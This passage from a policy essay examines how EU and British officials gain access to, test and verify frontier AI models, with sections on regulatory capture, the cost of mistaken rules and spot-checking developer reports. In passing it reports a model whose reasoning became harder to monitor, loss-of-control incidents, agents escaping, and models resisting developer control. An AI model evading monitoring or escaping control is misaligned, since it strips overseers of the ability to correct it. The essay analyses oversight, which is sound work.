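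The institute probably took somewhat longer than six days, since it must have had the model before the announcement. Hacking is also one of the easier dangers to test, because testers can check automatically and at once whether an attack has worked. Testing whether a model would help someone grow a virus, or would resist its developer's control, takes longer, and the results are easier to dispute. Still, the Mythos tests are good evidence against the claim that a public authority cannot understand frontier models.

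Other governments may struggle to copy the institute because experts are scarce. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Even well-paid officials may therefore have to borrow a developer's computers to test its model.

### Access that officials have to ask for

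Even if officials are as skilled as the developer's staff, they still have less information. Suppose Tern's developer tried three versions of the laboratory exercise that measures how much the model helps beginners. With Tern's help, beginners completed 44%, 48% and 53% of the steps, and the developer's limit is 50%. If its staff sincerely decide that the 53% came from a badly designed exercise and leave it out, the report will be misleading even though every number in it is true. The Code requires all relevant results, but the developer is the first to judge what is relevant, and officials can't ask for a result they don't know exists.

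The Commission had a more basic problem in the spring of 2026, when it could not test Anthropic's Mythos, the most worrying model. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May. The Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, but its spokesman Thomas Regnier could not say whether they would lead to access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he also avoided a question about whether the Commission had asked for it. Anthropic had recently declined to discuss the model's cyber risks with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* says this was reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

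The EU's position has slowly improved since then. Anthropic proposed in late May to give ENISA access to Mythos. Negotiations over the type and scope of that access then took months, and American restrictions on foreign users complicated them further, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

Part of the work fell to the EU, which first had to set up a framework for using the model securely, according to a source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. This was a sensible precaution, because someone who broke into ENISA's account could use the model to attack the systems that ENISA helps to protect.

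On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that selected partners had by then been using the model for three months. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) adds that ENISA had also received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra.

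American export controls explain only part of the delay, because about seven weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos and Anthropic's offer to ENISA, and the US government did not impose the controls until June.

It is also unclear how much the Commission's new powers helped. In the spring, Regnier had promised that once the powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it. But when the access came, he credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The access went to ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The case shows that the EU can now get access to a frontier model by negotiating, but not that the AI Office can get it from an unwilling developer.

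A better test would be Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave to neither ENISA nor the British institute. If Anthropic has not placed that version on the EU market, its lawyers could dispute the Commission's right to demand it.

Britain has experts who can test a model within days, but they have to ask for access. The EU can demand access to many models but has few people to test them. Farrell wants the EU to combine its legal powers with British pay and recruitment methods. This seems right, because the experts would also make the powers more useful. An official who knows how a good test works is more likely to notice when a report omits one.

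Some of a developer's decisions have no technical answer, even for skilled officials with full access. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was cautious because it risks overstating the danger instead of missing it. OpenAI was less cautious when it found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, relied mainly on the model's alignment, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability.

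Martino Lena suggests that the next revision of the Code include a public list of the points at which developers make such choices. Developers would have to explain what they chose at each point, and the AI Office could compare their answers. The list would help officials notice when one developer differs from all the others, though it would not show which choice is right. Officials could start soon, because all of her examples come from already public documents.

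### Information from interested parties

Regulatory capture means that regulation serves the companies it covers instead of the public. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can protect them from competition. For example, the US board that regulated airlines had not allowed any new major airline since it was created in 1938. The airlines had much more reason to lobby than passengers did, because each airline gained a great deal while each passenger lost only a little on each ticket.

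*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that regulatory capture need not involve corruption. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how it can start when officials recognise how little they know and ask for help from people who know more. In AI, these people often work for the dominant companies. Rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources make capture more likely, and frontier AI has all three.

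Capture can also make rules too strict. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who might use a central regulator to hold it back.

In Europe, the most specific accusations concern the drafting of the Code of Practice. In 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that developers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Most other participants could mainly send written comments and vote on questions online. The groups concluded that this helped developers weaken the Code. The politicians who wrote to Virkkunen that March had a similar worry about the draft.

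The workshops gave developers a better opportunity to influence the Code, but they don't show how much developers changed it. The drafters had a good reason to meet them separately, since only developers knew which tests were practical. However the meetings were run, the drafters also had to consider what developers would accept, because signing is voluntary and a code that no major developer signed would have been nearly useless. The final text was still too strict for Meta, and it gives signatories no exception for falling behind a rival. It looks more like a compromise than a document the companies wrote for themselves.

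Researchers have found similar concerns in the United States. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how companies influence AI policy. Agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the management of information in 9. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no rules, weak rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. These are informed opinions and don't measure how often capture happens. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, go further and describe AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

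Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned of the opposite danger, which he calls "moat digging". A company can keep out smaller competitors by supporting rules that it can easily afford to follow and they cannot.

Ferguson's warning fits some proposals better than others. A licence that took two years and many lawyers to obtain would protect the companies that already had one. The EU's strictest duties give leading companies little protection from competitors, because they mostly spare companies that train smaller models. Mistral also asked the EU to postpone these duties, which would be strange if it had expected them to keep competitors out. The evidence from Europe therefore suggests weak rules more than rules that protect the leading companies.

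Companies can also misuse the warning about regulatory capture by raising it to defeat a rule that would hurt their own business, a tactic that *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, names in its title. It helps to ask who would pay for a particular rule and who could still enter the market under it.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of capture in what companies tell regulators. American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the sources that each comment cited. One theory of capture predicts that companies overwhelm officials with technical material, so their comments should contain a lot of it.

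In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and government bodies 2.2 times. Universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses, which mostly cited websites. About half of businesses' comments cited the company's own material, but self-citation was not clearly more common among businesses than among other groups. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

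Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators. Comments are the most open way to influence a rule, but companies also have lobbyists, friendly journalists and invitations to testify before Congress. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did, so some firms may leave the detailed arguments to them. The study didn't measure whether the comments changed any rules, but it does show that universities and campaigners can supply officials with a lot of evidence if asked.

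### What a mistaken rule can cost

Poorly informed officials may impose a rule that does more harm than good. Economists have measured part of this kind of harm for the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

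Huge numbers of apps in an app store have hardly any users, so many of the departures probably did users little harm. The apps that nobody launched may have mattered more, because it is very hard to predict which new apps will become popular. If one new app in 10,000 becomes a great success and developers launch 500,000 fewer, users lose about 50 great successes without knowing it. The authors used a model of the app market to estimate that the GDPR would in the long run reduce both the use of apps and their benefit to users by about a third.

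The change in 2018 was so large and sudden that the law probably caused much of it. But the law affected the whole store at once, so the study had no similar group of unaffected apps for comparison. Something else at the same time, such as a change in Google's own policies, might have contributed. The long-run estimate also depends on assumptions about apps that never existed. And the study did not put a value on the privacy that people gained, so it does not show whether the law did more harm than good.

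Only some of this applies to frontier AI. Someone who makes an app as a hobby may earn a few hundred euros a year, less than an afternoon of legal advice would cost. Tern's developer earns €5 billion a year in Europe and will not leave because of tests that cost €200 million. The strictest duties also apply to only 5 to 15 companies, so they cannot drive away large numbers of small developers. The study is more relevant to a growing company that might avoid training a larger model in order to stay below the threshold, and to the many small businesses covered by the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses.

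Users can still lose a lot if a rule delays a frontier model. In the worked example, society gained €300 million from the precaution. Suppose the precaution delays Tern by two months, and Europeans would get €1.8 billion a year more benefit from Tern than from whatever they would use instead. The delay costs them one sixth of that, or €300 million, which cancels the gain. Officials can't easily observe this loss, and users rarely complain about a product they have never tried. The loss will be much smaller, however, if a rival sells a model that is nearly as good.

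Officials don't have to be right every time to do more good than harm. Suppose they require one extra test for each model at a cost of €200 million, and that some of these tests turn out to be useless. A useful test prevents €500 million of expected harm. The officials break even if this share of their tests is useful:

€200 million ÷ €500 million = 40%

If a useful test prevented €2 billion of expected harm, regulators would break even by being right 10% of the time. Officials who know little should therefore concentrate on cheap rules against very serious dangers, because such rules can be worthwhile even if they are wrong most of the time. The more expensive a rule is, the more officials need to know before they impose it. This is also a reason to apply the strictest duties to a few powerful models and leave thousands of small companies alone.

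### Whether to wait for better evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* calls the difficulty of acting under such uncertainty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they have good evidence may impose useless or harmful rules, but if they wait, a dangerous ability may appear suddenly while they are unprepared.

People with very different aims have called for AI policy to rest on evidence. They include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, and a group of academics, among them Percy Liang, who often writes with Narayanan and Kapoor. Few people would argue for policy without evidence, so the dispute is about how much is needed and who must produce it.

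Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), reply that a high standard of proof can lead governments to neglect dangers that are hard to study. They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. These comparisons do not show that AI companies are doing the same. The harm from smoking was also well documented by then, which is not true of loss of control. But Tran and colleagues find it hard to reconcile companies' calls for evidence-based policy with how little evidence the companies cite in their own comments.

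Casper and colleagues point out that governments can make rules whose purpose is to produce evidence, and they list 15 aims for such rules. For example, a government can require developers to register their most capable models, report incidents, document their risk assessments and let outsiders check them. It can also protect employees who raise concerns. If the dangers turn out to be small, the reports will help to show that and to justify relaxing stricter rules.

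A government can avoid much of the dilemma by demanding information now and postponing burdensome restrictions until it knows more. Reporting an incident burdens a developer far less than withholding a model. Even people who doubt that AI will soon cause a catastrophe can accept reporting duties, and Narayanan and Kapoor have already supported more transparency.

It does not fully remove the dilemma. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, so a government that waits for a convincing report about a biological weapon may act too late. Someone also has to decide what the evidence justifies. If a test shows that Tern helps beginners with 48% of a dangerous procedure, officials will know more but may disagree just as much about whether to allow Tern's release.

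The Commission's experience nevertheless supports disclosure duties. In November, the Commission still had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been. Without those numbers, nobody can estimate how often agents escape, and if the law did not let officials ask for them, officials would have to hope that the companies volunteered them.

### Ways to check what developers report

The Scientific Panel, whose warnings can prompt the Commission to look into a model, gives the AI Office some of the knowledge it lacks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to Uuk. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office was following the panel's advice when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. At the panel's meeting in October, Virkkunen also spoke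 of loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and organisations that evaluate models. A group that hears about problems at several companies can notice what those problems have in common, which no single developer is well placed to do.

The panel also has limits. Its 60 members advise the AI Office but don't run its investigations, and they come from a fairly small community of researchers, some of whom have strong views about how dangerous AI is. Bengio, for example, helped to write the Code, signed the letter that asked the Commission to enforce it, and now sits on the panel that advises on enforcement. He may be right each time, but officials should treat his views in these three roles as one person's opinion, and they need to hear from qualified sceptics as well.

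Officials can also repeat some of a developer's tests to see whether they get the same results. Suppose Tern's developer reports 20 results and has misreported four. If officials repeat five of the tests, chosen at random, they have about a 72% chance of finding at least one false result. If only one of the 20 is false, the chance falls to 25%, but the developer can't know in advance which five they will choose. Because the Commission can fine a company for supplying misleading information, even an occasional check gives developers a reason to report accurately.

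The method works only if officials can use the version of the model that the developer tested, with the same safeguards switched off. It also can't reveal a danger that nobody has designed a test for. Farrell notes that the Commission has begun to fund third-party evaluations through a €9 million tender. That is less than a twentieth of what the precaution cost in the worked example, so it will pay for spot checks but not for a second full assessment of every frontier model.

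Hungary has proposed a much more ambitious plan, under which EU experts could slow or stop work inside developers. The experts would form a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) and carry out their own risk assessments, according to the news site 444. Hungary's informal paper of October 2026 also called for a network of national contact points to handle cases in which a developer loses control of a model, and for evaluators who are vetted and security-cleared in advance, according to Calea Europeană.

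Hungary's proposal addresses a weakness of written requests for information. An inspector at OpenAI in May might have heard about the message board directly from the team that had seen it.

The EU would struggle to staff such a team. Placing six people at each of five developers would take 30 people, and if they all came from the AI Office's present safety team, only eight would be left for its other work. The EU also has no clear right to station officials permanently in a company's offices. Most of those offices are in the United States, whose government tried in June to stop even Anthropic's own foreign employees from using one of the company's models. Without American agreement, the team might be able to work only at European developers such as Mistral, where it could do little about the most capable models.

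Inspectors who work beside a developer's staff for years may also start to see problems from the company's point of view. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at power plants, limits how long each may stay at the same plant. An EU team would need a similar limit. The AI Office's six-year limit on contracts is bad for its expertise, but it would help keep inspectors independent.

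If inspectors had the power to stop a project, a developer whose model later caused a disaster could argue that the EU had approved it by letting it go ahead. Officials who feared this blame might stop too many projects. It would be better to begin with inspectors who can look at everything and report to the Commission, which would use its existing powers to order changes. The inspectors would not have to make a decision worth billions on the spot, and a company could challenge the Commission's decision in court.

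Even with all these remedies, a developer would probably still know more about its model than officials do, but that knowledge may not help the public if nobody else can check it. Suppose one developer has tested its model thoroughly, another has persuaded itself that a weak test was enough, and both sincerely announce that their models are safe. Customers, insurers and governments can't tell the two announcements apart, so they have to trust both or neither. They then either rely on a model that nobody has tested properly or give the careful developer no credit for what it knows. An official who repeated five of each company's tests would know far less about either model than its developer, but might well find out which announcement to believe.
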